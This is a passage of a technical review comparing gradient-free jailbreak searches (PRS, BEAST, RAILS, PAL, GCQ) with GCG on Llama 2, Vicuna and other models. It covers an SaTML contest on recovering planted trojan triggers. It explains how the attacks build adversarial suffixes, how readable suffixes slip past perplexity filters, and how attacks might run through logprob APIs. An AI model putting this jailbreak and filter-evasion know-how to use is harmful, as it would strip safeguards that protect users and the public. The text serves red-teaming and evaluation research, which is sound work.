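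### Does PRS beat GCG?

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their 100% success rate on all three sizes of Llama 2 with GCG success rates of 54% on the 7-billion-parameter model, 30% on the 13-billion and 38% on the 70-billion. However, they took the GCG figures from other papers and did not run both attacks under the same conditions.

The 30% and 38% come from Mazeika and colleagues, who used their own requests and judge. Their 400 text behaviours include 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 100 that depend on an accompanying passage of context. For the copyright requests, a separate program checks whether the model has reproduced the protected text. If the GCG averages cover the whole set, they include requests that can fail because the model hasn't memorized the text, however good the suffix is. AdvBench doesn't require the model to reproduce protected text. The two judges also apply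 different standards.

Mazeika and colleagues themselves called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless" when the length of the generated reply had not been standardised, because that length affects the ASR under phrase matching. That judgement is too harsh for a difference between 38% and 100%, which is unlikely to come from reply length alone. But GCG's results on Llama 2 range from 17.2% in the short runs by Ciosek and colleagues to 55% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so a borrowed figure can easily make a rival attack look much better or worse than it would in a new test.

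A more serious problem is that the borrowed GCG runs lacked two advantages that PRS had, the prompt template and a starting suffix that had worked on an easier request. GCG could have used both, because neither depends on searching without gradients.

On Llama-2-7B, PRS with the template but without self-transfer reached 50%, slightly below the 54% that the researchers quote for GCG. The difference is two requests on a test of 50. PRS's lead on this model therefore appears only after self-transfer, which would probably help GCG too. The Llama-3-8B result is a more impressive demonstration of random search, but it has no GCG figure for comparison.

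A fair test would run both searches with and without the template, starting from both an ordinary suffix and a borrowed one, on the same requests with the same judge and budget. The searches would then differ only in whether they draw replacements at random or from a gradient shortlist. Later studies come closer by matching budgets or by using random target strings, for which a persuasive template doesn't help.

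The PRS results do support the claim that an attacker who can read the first token's logprob, write a good template and reuse a successful suffix can break these models without their weights. The borrowed figures can't establish whether GCG could have done the same. That matters little to a developer deciding what to expose, but it is essential for judging how much information the gradient contains.

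### The trojan contest

Andriushchenko and colleagues also report a result from a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The contest had the advantage of giving every team the same task and scoring.

The organisers gave participants five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a secret trigger, or trojan, planted by tampering with its safety training (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when its trigger followed the request. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible across a set of requests. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning greater harm, and a team's final result was the sum of its average scores on the five models.

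Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion won with an entry based on random search. Their PRS paper reports a score of −30.22 for random search over a reduced set of tokens, against −29.21 and −19.89 for the second and third entries. The official scores for the same three teams were −33.41, −29.70 and −20.45. The models scored 12.05 in total without any trojan and −37.73 with the planted triggers.

The winning team combined random search with information from the models' weights. Rando and colleagues report that random search became very inefficient when it had to choose from all 32,001 tokens in the models' vocabulary, so the team used the weights to narrow the choice. All five models came from the same base model, so if a token was in one model's trigger, its embedding should have changed unusually far in that model. For each model, the team kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most from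 those in all four others.

For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens. The team limited its trojans to five tokens, so the number of possible strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion. This narrowed the search far more than GCG's shortlists do, but it required access to several closely related models. An attacker who could only read logprobs could not have done it.

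The team also used gradients to narrow the random search. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse with nearly the same message each time, so the team computed the gradient for making that message less likely and searched only the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. On model 4, the resulting trojan scored −7.09, beating the planted trigger's −5.18. The only other submission to beat a planted trigger came from the fifth-placed team, which scored −6.02 on the same model. The winning team's trojan shared no tokens with the planted trigger.

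Models 1 and 4 account for 3.1 of the 3.7 points by which the team beat the runner-up in the official scores. This result fits the view that random search works well once something else has narrowed the choice of tokens, and that a gradient is one good way to narrow it. It gives little support to the idea that random search makes gradients unnecessary.

The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, also used differences between embeddings to pick out likely tokens, but then ranked their combinations by comparing the models' internal representations, without a random search. The third team, Cod, did not compare embeddings. Its program combined and mutated promising strings and ran GCG on them. Rando and colleagues credit GCG with the largest improvements in that search. Cod finished 9.2 points behind Mitka, but 7.6 of those points came from model 5, where Mitka recovered almost the exact planted trigger and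 Cod found nothing that worked.

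## Beam search over the model's own likely tokens

The winners of the trojan contest used the models' weights to narrow the choice of tokens before they searched. BEAST, the beam-search attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, narrows the choice by drawing tokens from the model's own next-token predictions. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that is easy to jailbreak, it found working suffixes for most requests within a minute on one graphics processor (GPU). However, it rarely worked on Llama-2-7B, and its success rate on Vicuna was much lower in several later tests.

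### How BEAST builds a suffix

Beam search is a common way to generate text. It extends several sequences in parallel, ranks all the results and keeps the best few, called the beam, whereas greedy decoding extends only one sequence. Text generators usually rank sequences by how probable the model finds them. BEAST instead ranks them by the perplexity of the target string, so it keeps the suffixes that make a reply beginning with "Sure" most likely.

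A chat model receives the user's message between markers that show where it begins and ends. To get new tokens, BEAST leaves off the closing marker so that the model predicts how the message might continue. To score a suffix, it puts the marker back so that the model predicts the reply. The algorithm's settings are the beam size k₁, the number of extensions k₂ and the suffix length L.

1. Run the model on the request without the closing marker, and draw k₁ different tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each token starts one suffix. The program doesn't score these.
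2. Run the model on each suffix in the beam, again without the closing marker, and draw k₂ different next tokens for each. This gives k₁ × k₂ candidates, all one token longer than before.
3. Add the closing marker to each candidate and compute the perplexity of the target string.
4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the lowest perplexity as the new beam.
5. If the best of them beats every earlier suffix, store it.
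6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the suffixes are L tokens long, then return the stored suffix.

In the example below, k₁ and k₂ are both 2, letters stand for tokens, and the perplexities are invented.

| Length | Candidates (perplexity of target string) | New beam | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B (not scored) | A, B | None |
| 2 | AC (40), AD (25), BE (30), BF (60) | AD, BE | AD (25) |
| 3 | ADG (28), ADH (12), BEI (20), BEJ (35) | ADH, BEI | ADH (12) |
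| 4 | ADHK (15), ADHL (18), BEIM (14), BEIN (22) | BEIM, ADHK | ADH (12) |

At length 4 every candidate is worse than ADH, but the program still keeps two of them and continues. If the search ended here, it would return the three-token suffix ADH. It would not have tested whether AC, which it dropped at length 2, could have led to a better suffix.

### What the model's predictions save and what they cost

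Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same number, k, and L to 40. With k = 15, the program scores 225 candidates at each of 39 steps, or 8,775 in all, and runs the model another 586 times to get proposals. A full GCG run scores 256,000 candidates, about 29 times as many.

This difference accounts for most of BEAST's speed. The full search took 2.65 minutes on Vicuna-7B, or about 55 candidates per second. GCG scores about 57 per second, based on the 9 seconds per step that Zhao and colleagues measured on a Llama 2 model of the same size. The two groups used different hardware, so the match is partly luck, but BEAST seems to be fast because it tries so few candidates rather than because it skips the backward pass.

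Drawing tokens from the model's predictions also makes the suffix easier to read. BEAST's suffixes often start as a plausible continuation of the request, such as a format or a word limit, before they turn into fragments. A filter that rejects improbable text catches them less often than it catches GCG's gibberish.

Readability falls as k rises, because the program must draw k different tokens at each step even when the model strongly favours one. If k is 15 and the favoured token has a probability of 0.97, the other 14 tokens must share the remaining 0.03. The program then ranks the candidates only by their effect on the target string, so it can easily choose an odd token.

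The main drawback of BEAST is that it can't revise a token once it has added it, whereas GCG and random search can change any position at any time. BEAST draws the first token at random and chooses the next few before the rest of the suffix exists. All 15 suffixes in the beam may also descend from the same early candidate and so differ only in their later tokens.

Extra time doesn't help much either, because the search ends when the suffix reaches its full length. To use more computing power, an attacker has to widen the beam or start again. A beam with k = 81 would score about as many candidates as GCG does, but most of the additional draws would be improbable tokens, and the suffix would be somewhat less readable.

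### The original results

Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, with one minute per request on an Nvidia A6000. Compared with no attack, BEAST raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 7% to 89% on Vicuna-7B, from 1% to 82% on Vicuna-13B and from 43% to 83% on Mistral-7B. It also scored 99% or 100% on three other models, but their rates were at least 93% without an attack, so those scores are weak evidence of BEAST's effectiveness.

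The one-minute limit cuts the search short. BEAST reached a 98% success rate on Vicuna-7B when given the full 2.65 minutes. It reached 66% in ten seconds with k = 3, after scoring only 351 candidates. Suffixes that work on Vicuna must therefore be quite common among likely continuations of the request.

Llama-2-7B was much harder to jailbreak. BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The other attacks they tried succeeded on at most 6%.

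The abstract compares BEAST's 89% success rate with that of a gradient-based attack that took over an hour to reach 70%. That attack is AutoDAN-2, which builds readable suffixes. GCG does not appear in the main comparison. AutoDAN-2 managed 20% under the one-minute limit, but it normally needs 66 minutes per request, so it had little chance of succeeding in one. The comparison shows that BEAST is fast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether gradients help.

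Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with GCG in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*. They followed BEAST's protocol and gave each attack the same time on the same GPU.

| Time per request | BEAST on Vicuna-7B | GCG on Vicuna-7B | BEAST on Mistral-7B | GCG on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 77% | 44% | 42% | 19% |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 61% | 50% | 25% |
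| 60 seconds | 94% | 74% | 57% | 26% |

BEAST leads throughout, although its lead on Vicuna-7B shrinks from 33 points to 20 as the time limit grows. Lian and colleagues could not run GCG on Vicuna-13B because it needed more than the GPU's 48 gigabytes of memory. BEAST reached 85% on that model in 60 seconds. The search without gradients was clearly the better choice on these models for an attacker with one GPU and little time, but a minute is a small fraction of a normal GCG run.

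### Five replies and a list of phrases

Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of five sampled replies contained no refusal phrase. A suffix with only a 20% chance of avoiding a refusal phrase in each reply would have a 67% chance of passing this test.

For 50 of the prompts, five paid workers also read each prompt and reply and judged whether the reply gave the information requested. They found a jailbreak in 96% of cases, close to the 98% from phrase matching. This is good evidence that the phrase list was not badly wrong on Vicuna-7B, but the workers saw no replies from other models.

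There is more reason to doubt the results on Llama 2. The paper prints one successful example for that model, in which the suffix turns a request for political disinformation into a request for an April Fools' joke. The model responded with a story about a faked alien invasion. BEAST is more prone to this problem than attacks that use gibberish suffixes, because its suffixes continue the user's sentence and can change the request.

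*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares using computation for further optimisation with using it to sample more replies to the same prompt. On every model tested, extra replies produced harmful answers more efficiently than extra BEAST steps. Later BEAST candidates improved on the first only on Llama 3.1 8B, whereas GCG's candidates improved consistently. On the other models, BEAST may still have been lowering the perplexity of the target string, but the GCG experiments by Zhu and colleagues showed that a more likely opening need not lead to a more harmful reply.

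### Readable suffixes and perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that are too improbable under a language model. Sadasivan and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request. With this filter in place, BEAST succeeded on 70% of requests against Vicuna-7B, compared with 14% for AutoDAN-2 in one minute. To get this result, they lowered k from 15 to 7, which weakened the search but made the suffix more readable.

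Lian and colleagues' results show the same trade-off as search time increases. Extending BEAST's search from 15 to 60 seconds raised the average perplexity of its prompts on Vicuna-7B from 82 to 157. The ASR rose from 77% to 94% without a filter but fell from 67% to 44% with one. GCG's prompts reached an average perplexity of 6,573 after 60 seconds, and none got through the filter and succeeded.

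So BEAST's suffixes are far less conspicuous than GCG's, but how conspicuous they are depends on the search settings. An attacker who expects a filter has to stop the search early or use a narrow beam.

### Later tests on Vicuna and Llama 2

Three later groups measured BEAST with model judges. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran it on ten models while comparing attacks under a text filter. Nurlanov and colleagues include it in the main results table of the RAILS paper. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, scored the same replies in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases and by using two model judges that had to agree.

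| Test | Requests | Test of success | Vicuna | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, one minute | 100 from AdvBench | No refusal phrase in at least one of five replies | 89% (7B) | 9% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 32% (13B) | 3% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | HarmBench, probably 41 | Harmfulness classifier | 12.2% (7B) | 0% |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | 320 from HarmBench | Two model judges | 44% (7B) | 8% |

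The results for Llama-2-7B are closer than they look. The percentages in the RAILS table fit a test of about 41 requests, and zero successes out of 41 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. BEAST is weak against this model in all four tests. The results differ much more for Vicuna, where the ASR ranges from 12.2% to 89%.

The computing budget can't explain the low figure from Boreiko and colleagues. They used k = 15 and 40 tokens with no time limit, the same settings with which Sadasivan and colleagues reached 98%.

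The number of replies could explain much of the difference. Boreiko and colleagues judged one reply per prompt. If every reply had a 32% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 85% of the time, close to the 82% that Sadasivan and colleagues report for Vicuna-13B. Requests differ in difficulty, so the actual increase would be smaller, but probably still large.

The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, also differed. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful answers. In the examples Sadasivan and colleagues print, Vicuna has its usual system prompt, which asks only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Vicuna has little safety training, so an explicit instruction to avoid harmful answers may well make a big difference.

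Li, Fung and colleagues scored BEAST's results both by refusal phrases and with model judges, which isolates the effect of the judge. On HarmBench, BEAST's ASR on Llama-2-7B was 39% by refusal phrases and 8% by the model judges. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 69% and 44%. On AdvBench, however, both scoring methods gave an ASR of about 24% for Vicuna-7B. This is far below the 89% originally reported, which was also measured on AdvBench with refusal phrases. Li, Fung and colleagues, however, used all 520 requests and an older version of Vicuna, and scored one final reply per prompt.

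In their tests, BEAST did better on HarmBench than on AdvBench for all four models, as scored by the model judges. This is also evidence against the idea that HarmBench requests are simply harder.

The RAILS row is harder to interpret. It gives BEAST 92.6% on Qwen-7B, 26.8% on Baichuan2-7B, 12.2% on Vicuna-7B and 4.9% on Llama-3-8B. By these figures Vicuna is much harder to attack than Qwen, yet GCG and PRS both did slightly better on Vicuna in the same table. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute their baseline figures to HarmBench and to Boreiko and colleagues, but the latter report different BEAST results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They also describe BEAST as taking its proposals from an auxiliary model, whereas the published algorithm takes them from the target. If the row comes from such a variant, its figures are for a somewhat different attack. I would not put much weight on the 12.2%.

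### BEAST and GCG with longer runs

GCG usually outperforms BEAST when it can run to its normal length. Boreiko and colleagues tested both attacks with the same requests, judge and system prompt. GCG's success rate was 36% on Llama-2-7B and 70% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 3% and 32% for BEAST. Across all ten models, GCG averaged 28% and BEAST 10%. Together with the one-minute results from Lian and colleagues, this suggests that BEAST is more successful in the first minute and GCG overtakes it later, though the two groups counted success differently.

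BEAST's failure on Llama 2 probably has more to do with its small number of candidates and its inability to revise earlier tokens than with its preference for natural text. Boreiko and colleagues restricted GCG to suffixes without very unusual word pairs, and it still succeeded on 24% of requests against Llama-2-7B. The comparison is imperfect because their restriction was looser than BEAST's sampling.

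Whether BEAST or GCG does better depends on the target model. On HarmBench, as scored by Li, Fung and colleagues' model judges, BEAST beat GCG by 44% to 22% on Vicuna-7B but lost by 8% to 26% on Llama-2-7B. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published ASRs for GCG on Llama-2-7B and AdvBench that range from 23.7% to 88%.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, by the lowest loss each reached on a set of harmful requests. BEAST did worse than most of the others, but the beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the computation allowed, so the ranking reflects BEAST at its usual length, not with the full budget. *Claudini* deals with this in its random-token benchmark by running several independent beam searches and keeping the best suffix.

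*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests safety training with an even smaller BEAST search, using a beam of 8, 12 extensions per suffix and 30 steps on 40 requests. This produces about 2,800 candidates per request, a third of the original number. The full version already does poorly on well-trained models, so a low ASR at these settings is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Could BEAST run through a chat API?

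BEAST computes no gradients, and scoring its 8,775 candidates takes a modest number of queries, fewer than the 10,000 iterations PRS allows for one search. But the published algorithm would not run through an ordinary chat API, because of how it generates candidates.

A chat API adds the closing marker before it runs the model, so it never returns the predictions that BEAST draws its tokens from. An interface that continues raw text from any point would work, because the attacker could leave the marker off. An attacker running an open model on their own hardware can also leave it off, and Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST only on open models.

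Scoring is a smaller obstacle. If an API returns probabilities only at each step of the reply the model writes, the attacker may see the probability of "Sure" but not of the rest of the target string. They could score only the first token, as PRS does, but without a template this would give the search less information.

The attacker could also take the proposals from a surrogate and use the target only for the logprobs that determine which candidates to keep. AdvDecoding, another beam search in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, gets its proposals from an auxiliary model. The search might work almost as well with this change, because the proposals mainly keep the suffix readable and the list of candidates short, and any competent language model can predict plausible text. This version would need the same kind of access as PAL, but no gradients from the surrogate.

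An attacker with text-only access would have to reuse suffixes found on another model, and BEAST's suffixes transfer poorly, even between related models. In Lian and colleagues' tests, suffixes that worked on 94% of requests against Vicuna-7B worked on only 19% against Vicuna-13B.

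## Controlled comparisons with and without gradients

PRS and BEAST differ from GCG in several ways besides the missing gradient, so comparing them with GCG can't isolate the gradient's contribution. A better test keeps GCG's search but fills the shortlists with random tokens instead of those the gradient ranks highest. The two versions need almost the same amount of computation, because computing the gradient is a small part of each step. In the few tests of this kind that researchers have run, the gradient helped somewhat or made no detectable difference. The target string, the starting suffix and the choice of which suffix to submit often mattered more.

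### The same search with random candidates

The closest comparison comes from *May I have your Attention?*, a paper on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page. The paper examines why GCG rarely works against SecAlign, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model to ignore such instructions. The researchers inserted an instruction to print a fixed word into 50 examples and searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model print it.

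On each example, the researchers ran GCG with its default settings, then ran the same search with 256 random tokens in each position's shortlist. Both runs started from the same random suffix. They then subtracted the random search's best loss from GCG's, so a negative result favours the gradient.

With one run per example, the difference averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 across examples. When the researchers averaged several runs from different starting suffixes, the mean was −0.2 and the standard deviation fell to 2.5. One search therefore often beat the other by a wide margin in a single run, but the winner depended mostly on the starting suffix and chance.

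An average over 50 examples with that spread has a margin of error of about 0.7, so the experiment rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. The gradient could have lowered the loss by as much as 0.9 on average, which would make the target string about 2.5 times as probable, or it could have raised the loss slightly.

SecAlign is also an unusually hard target. With suffixes of this length, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of examples against a defended Llama 3 model and 32.5% against a defended Mistral model. Both searches probably failed in many of the paired runs, and the gradient might help more against an easier target.

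The same paper introduces ASTRA, an attack that uses gradients more successfully. It first looks for a suffix that makes the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier token matters, concentrate on the injected instruction. It then uses that suffix as the starting point for ordinary GCG. With 20 tokens, ASTRA succeeded on 20% of examples against the Llama model and 75% against the Mistral model. Gradients may work better with this attention-based loss. But the researchers did not try ASTRA with random candidates, so the gain could also come from the new loss, which a program with access to the weights can compute without gradients.

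### GCG++ with and without gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues ran a similar test on jailbreaking while developing GCG++, an improved version of GCG. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if the model reproduced the target string word for word. This measures how well a search optimises, but not whether the rest of the reply was harmful.

GCG++ changes three things:

- **The target string matches the model's format.** Llama 2 has a strong tendency to begin its replies with a space token. GCG's usual target begins directly with "Sure", so the search also has to overcome this habit. GCG++ puts the space into the target string.
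- **A hinge loss can replace the usual loss.** It stops rewarding the search for a target token once that token is the model's first choice.
- **The program wastes fewer candidates.** It skips suffixes that it has already tested. It also fills every batch to 512, whereas the original code discards 5–10% of each batch as invalid.

The hinge loss uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For a target token with logit l_y, the loss is

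max(0, highest logit of any other token − l_y)

If "Sure" has a logit of 5 and the highest logit among the other tokens is 8, the loss is 3. Once "Sure" has the highest logit, the loss is 0 and the search can focus on the rest of the target string. The usual loss would keep rewarding increases in the probability of "Sure" even though greedy decoding would already pick it.

The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

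| Attack | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 56% |
| GCG with hinge loss | 34% | 50% |
| GCG with matched target string | 62% | 76% |
| GCG++ | 80% | 88% or 94% |
| GCG++ with random candidates | Not given | 78% |

The random version beat the original GCG by 22 points, but it also had the matched target string and other improvements that GCG lacked. Only the comparison with GCG++ shows the effect of the gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues report 94% for GCG++ and 78% for the random version, and conclude that gradients are "only moderately useful for GCG-style attacks".

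The gap may be smaller. Their paper gives 94% for GCG++ at 1,000 steps in the text but 88% in the ablation table. The lower figure seems to be for a version with the usual loss, because the researchers describe it as GCG plus the matched target string and the minor improvements. The random version also used the usual loss, so 88% is probably the fairer comparison. The gap would then be 10 points, or five requests out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

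Another measure of the gradient's value is how many extra candidates would make up for losing it. GCG++ reached 80% in 500 steps with gradients and 78% in 1,000 steps with random candidates. On these figures, doubling the number of candidates roughly compensates for the missing gradient. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it's much lower than the tenfold advantage in the earlier invented example.

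The improvements to GCG overlap, so how much each one helps depends on which others are already in place. Adding the matched target string to GCG raised its success rate on Llama 2 from 56% to 76% at 1,000 steps, and the researchers credit the string with the largest effect. But GCG++ with the usual loss reached 78% at 500 steps without the string, and adding it raised that to only 80%. Skipping repeats and filling the batches were therefore worth about 22 points together, without the string.

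One possible reason is that GCG can accept a worse suffix, so it may return to one it has just left. A gradient shortlist makes this more likely because the program draws 512 candidates from only 5,120 possible replacements. If the shortlist includes the replacement that restores the previous suffix, that suffix has about a 10% chance of appearing in the next batch. With random draws from all 640,000 replacements, the chance is below 0.1%. Skipping repeats may therefore fix a problem that the gradient makes worse.

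None of these improvements works everywhere. Adding the space to the target string cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 90% to 22%, because Vicuna, unlike Llama 2, does not tend to output that space. The hinge loss worsened GCG's results on Llama 2 but raised the GCG++ success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 96%. A comparison of two searches can therefore be misleading if the target string suits the model in only one of them.

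### Borrowed gradients: PAL and RAL

Hayase and colleagues describe each GCG iteration as a filtering step followed by a selection step, and only filtering needs a gradient. An attacker with access to the target's logprobs can therefore use them for selection and either filter with a surrogate model or skip filtering.

PAL, the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, takes the first approach.

1. Run GCG++ on the surrogate to find a starting suffix.
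2. Compute the token gradient on the surrogate and draw 128 candidates from its shortlists.
3. Run the surrogate on all 128 and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
4. Query the target about those 32 and make the one with the lowest target loss the new suffix.
5. Fine-tune the surrogate on the target's replies if desired, then return to step 2.

The PAL paper also tested RAL, a simpler attack without a surrogate model. RAL proposes 32 random candidates at each step and sends all of them to the target. Both attacks had a limit of 25,000 queries per request. PAL used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and attacked Llama-2-7B as though it were behind an API.

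| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Exact target string | Harmful reply | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL without fine-tuning | 38% | 48% | $1.54 |
| PAL with fine-tuning | 36% | 42% | $1.93 |
| RAL | 10% | 26% | $0.60 |

Two of the researchers read the replies and counted an attack as successful if any reply during the run was clearly harmful. By this measure, PAL succeeded on 11 more of the 50 requests than RAL. RAL's successes cost less, mainly because it doesn't need a local processor to run a surrogate model.

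PAL's 22-point lead over RAL shows that a surrogate helps, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's gradients do, because PAL has two other advantages. It starts from a suffix that already works on another model, whereas RAL has no surrogate to supply one. After filtering candidates by gradient, PAL also filters them by the surrogate's measured loss, which requires only forward passes, and discards three quarters of them before querying the target model. The paper doesn't test a version of PAL with the same starting suffix and loss filter but random proposals, which would isolate the effect of the gradients.

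The surrogate does not seem to have been a very accurate guide. In tests on Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning, the surrogate's loss tended to rise or level off as the target's loss fell. The researchers suggest that the two losses probably agree on random candidates but not on the best ones. If so, the surrogate could still reject poor candidates without being able to identify the best one. Fine-tuning made its loss track the target's more closely, but PAL's success rate on Llama-2-7B was slightly lower with fine-tuning.

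### Filtering without a surrogate

Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), the attack by Hayase and colleagues, also uses a surrogate to save queries, but its published algorithm needs no gradient. GCQ keeps a list of the best suffixes so far. At each iteration, it creates many variants of the best suffix, each with one random token change, and scores them on the surrogate. It sends only the variants with the lowest surrogate loss to the target, and adds any that beat the worst suffix on the list. In one setting, the surrogate scored 8,192 candidates per iteration and the target scored 32.

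The list lets the search return to an earlier suffix if the current one yields no improvement. It also lets the program stop scoring a candidate as soon as its loss exceeds that of the worst suffix on the list, which cut the total cost by about 30%.

To measure how much the quality of the filter matters, the researchers tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting it to comply with a request. They ran 500 iterations with 512 candidates each, and describe the test as replacing the target's gradients with those of a related model. The attack succeeded 79.1% of the time when Vicuna-7B itself was the guide and 38.8% when the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna was. Suffixes optimised only on the larger model never worked on Vicuna-7B.

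This is the strongest evidence in these papers that the information used for filtering matters. But no run used random candidates, so an unguided search could score above or below 38.8%. A misleading filter can be worse than none because it keeps excluding replacements that would have worked, whereas random proposals are inefficient but don't exclude anything.

In a separate experiment, Hayase and colleagues removed the filter. They call the gradient "a rather weak signal" and changed the search to make up for its absence. GCG spreads its candidates over all the positions in the suffix. The modified search first tries one replacement at each position, then uses the rest of its candidates at the position where the loss fell most. The first round takes only 20 queries for a 20-token suffix and gives a measured indication of where a change will help.

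On Vicuna-7B, this search with gradients needed about half as many queries as the original GCG to reach the same success rate. With random replacements, it still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. If the 30% figure also refers to queries, the search needed roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as many queries with random candidates as with gradient-guided ones. The GCG++ results suggested a factor of about two on a different model, which is fairly close.

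This experiment also shows how easily a gradient-free attack can seem better than a gradient-guided one when their search procedures differ. The random version beat the original GCG because it had a better search procedure. With the same procedure, GCG beat the random version.

### RAILS: a bare search that roughly matches GCG

In the main tests of RAILS, by Nurlanov and colleagues, the search generated 1,024 candidates at each iteration, each with one random token change to the current suffix. Like GCG, it then moved to the candidate with the lowest loss, even if that loss was higher than the current suffix's. It ran for 400 to 600 iterations, so it scored up to 614,400 candidates per request.

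#### The prefix-matching loss

The usual loss gives credit for every target token, including later ones that the model would never reach because its reply has already gone a different way. RAILS adds an auto-regressive loss that withholds this credit. For target token number k, the loss is

- 100, if the model's greedy reply differs from the target string anywhere before token k
- the negative logprob of token k otherwise

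Suppose the target string has four tokens and the model's greedy reply matches only the first. The first two tokens contribute their negative logprobs, and the last two contribute 100 each. A candidate that also matches the second token removes one of the penalties of 100, which outweighs almost any change in the probabilities. The program therefore ranks candidates mainly by how many opening tokens they match. The full loss gives this rule a weight of 0.9 and the usual loss a weight of 0.1. PAL ranks its candidates in a similar way when it reads logprobs from an API, to avoid paying for tokens that the model will not reach.

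#### Choosing from the search history

The program records every candidate it scores. When the search ends, it picks 100 suffixes from this history. Half have the lowest loss. The other half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen iterations. These may have a higher loss but are less alike. The program then gets the model's reply to each suffix and uses a classifier to check whether the reply is harmful. For the final attack, it keeps up to 20 suffixes whose replies were classified as harmful, and it uses a second classifier to check whether any of those replies counts as a success.

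Suffixes with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies from the same part of the run, so if one draws a reply that starts with the target string and then refuses, the others probably will too. Mixing in suffixes from other iterations raised the success rate at the classifier stage from about 78% to 86%.

#### The ablation

Nurlanov and colleagues compared versions of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B. Each had 250,000 candidate evaluations and a 20-token suffix.

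| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2% |
| One final suffix instead of 20 | 78 ± 3% |
| Without the prefix-matching loss | 77 ± 1% |
| Bare search, one suffix chosen by loss | 42 ± 4% |
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |

The bare search is the relevant comparison for judging the gradient, and it scored three points lower than GCG. The researchers say this confirms that simple local search is as effective as gradient-based methods at optimising the loss, but the data don't support so strong a claim. If the ± figures are standard errors, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 6.4, and its 95% interval runs from a 10-point lead for random candidates to a 16-point lead for the gradient. If they are standard deviations across runs, the interval depends on the number of runs.

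Overlapping error bars show only that the experiment didn't detect a difference. To show that two searches perform equally well, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Repeating the runs on the same requests also doesn't show whether the result would hold for other requests. If this test also used about 41 requests, each one accounts for about 2.4 percentage points, and a different set could shift the comparison.

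The ablation shows that the gradient matters less than the final selection. RAILS scored 2 points lower when it submitted only one suffix and 3 points lower without the prefix-matching loss, so the search history and classifier must account for most of the 38-point gap between the bare search and the full method. GCG also scores hundreds of thousands of candidates and could choose from them in the same way, but the paper does not test that combination.

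The 78% figure for one final suffix also reflects more than one try, because RAILS checked the target's replies to as many as 100 suffixes and chose one that worked. An attacker with direct access to the model could do the same, so the result is a fair measure of risk. But it gives RAILS many more chances to find a harmful reply than a standard GCG run gets.

#### Results on other models

In the main tests, RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests against Llama-2-7B (compared with 43.9% for GCG), 92.7% against Llama-3-8B (9.0%), and all requests against Vicuna-7B (90.2%), Qwen-7B (80.5%) and Baichuan2-7B (78.0%). Nurlanov and colleagues took the GCG figures from other papers, in which GCG did not have 20 suffixes to choose from or a classifier to pick them. PRS did slightly better than RAILS on Llama-3-8B, at 95%.

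RAILS first succeeded after an average of 12 iterations on Vicuna and 22 on Qwen, compared with 61 on Llama-3-8B and 173 on Llama-2-7B. It tested about 12,000 candidates for Vicuna and 177,000 for Llama 2. Working suffixes are evidently common enough on weakly trained models that random changes find them quickly. On Llama 2, the search needed most of the budget of a standard GCG run, and the number of iterations varied widely between requests.

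### PRS and GCG under one fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues also included PRS in the tests in which GCG beat BEAST, and they repeated every attack with a limit on how unnatural the prompt could be. They measured this with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from how often it follows the previous one in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. Their filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

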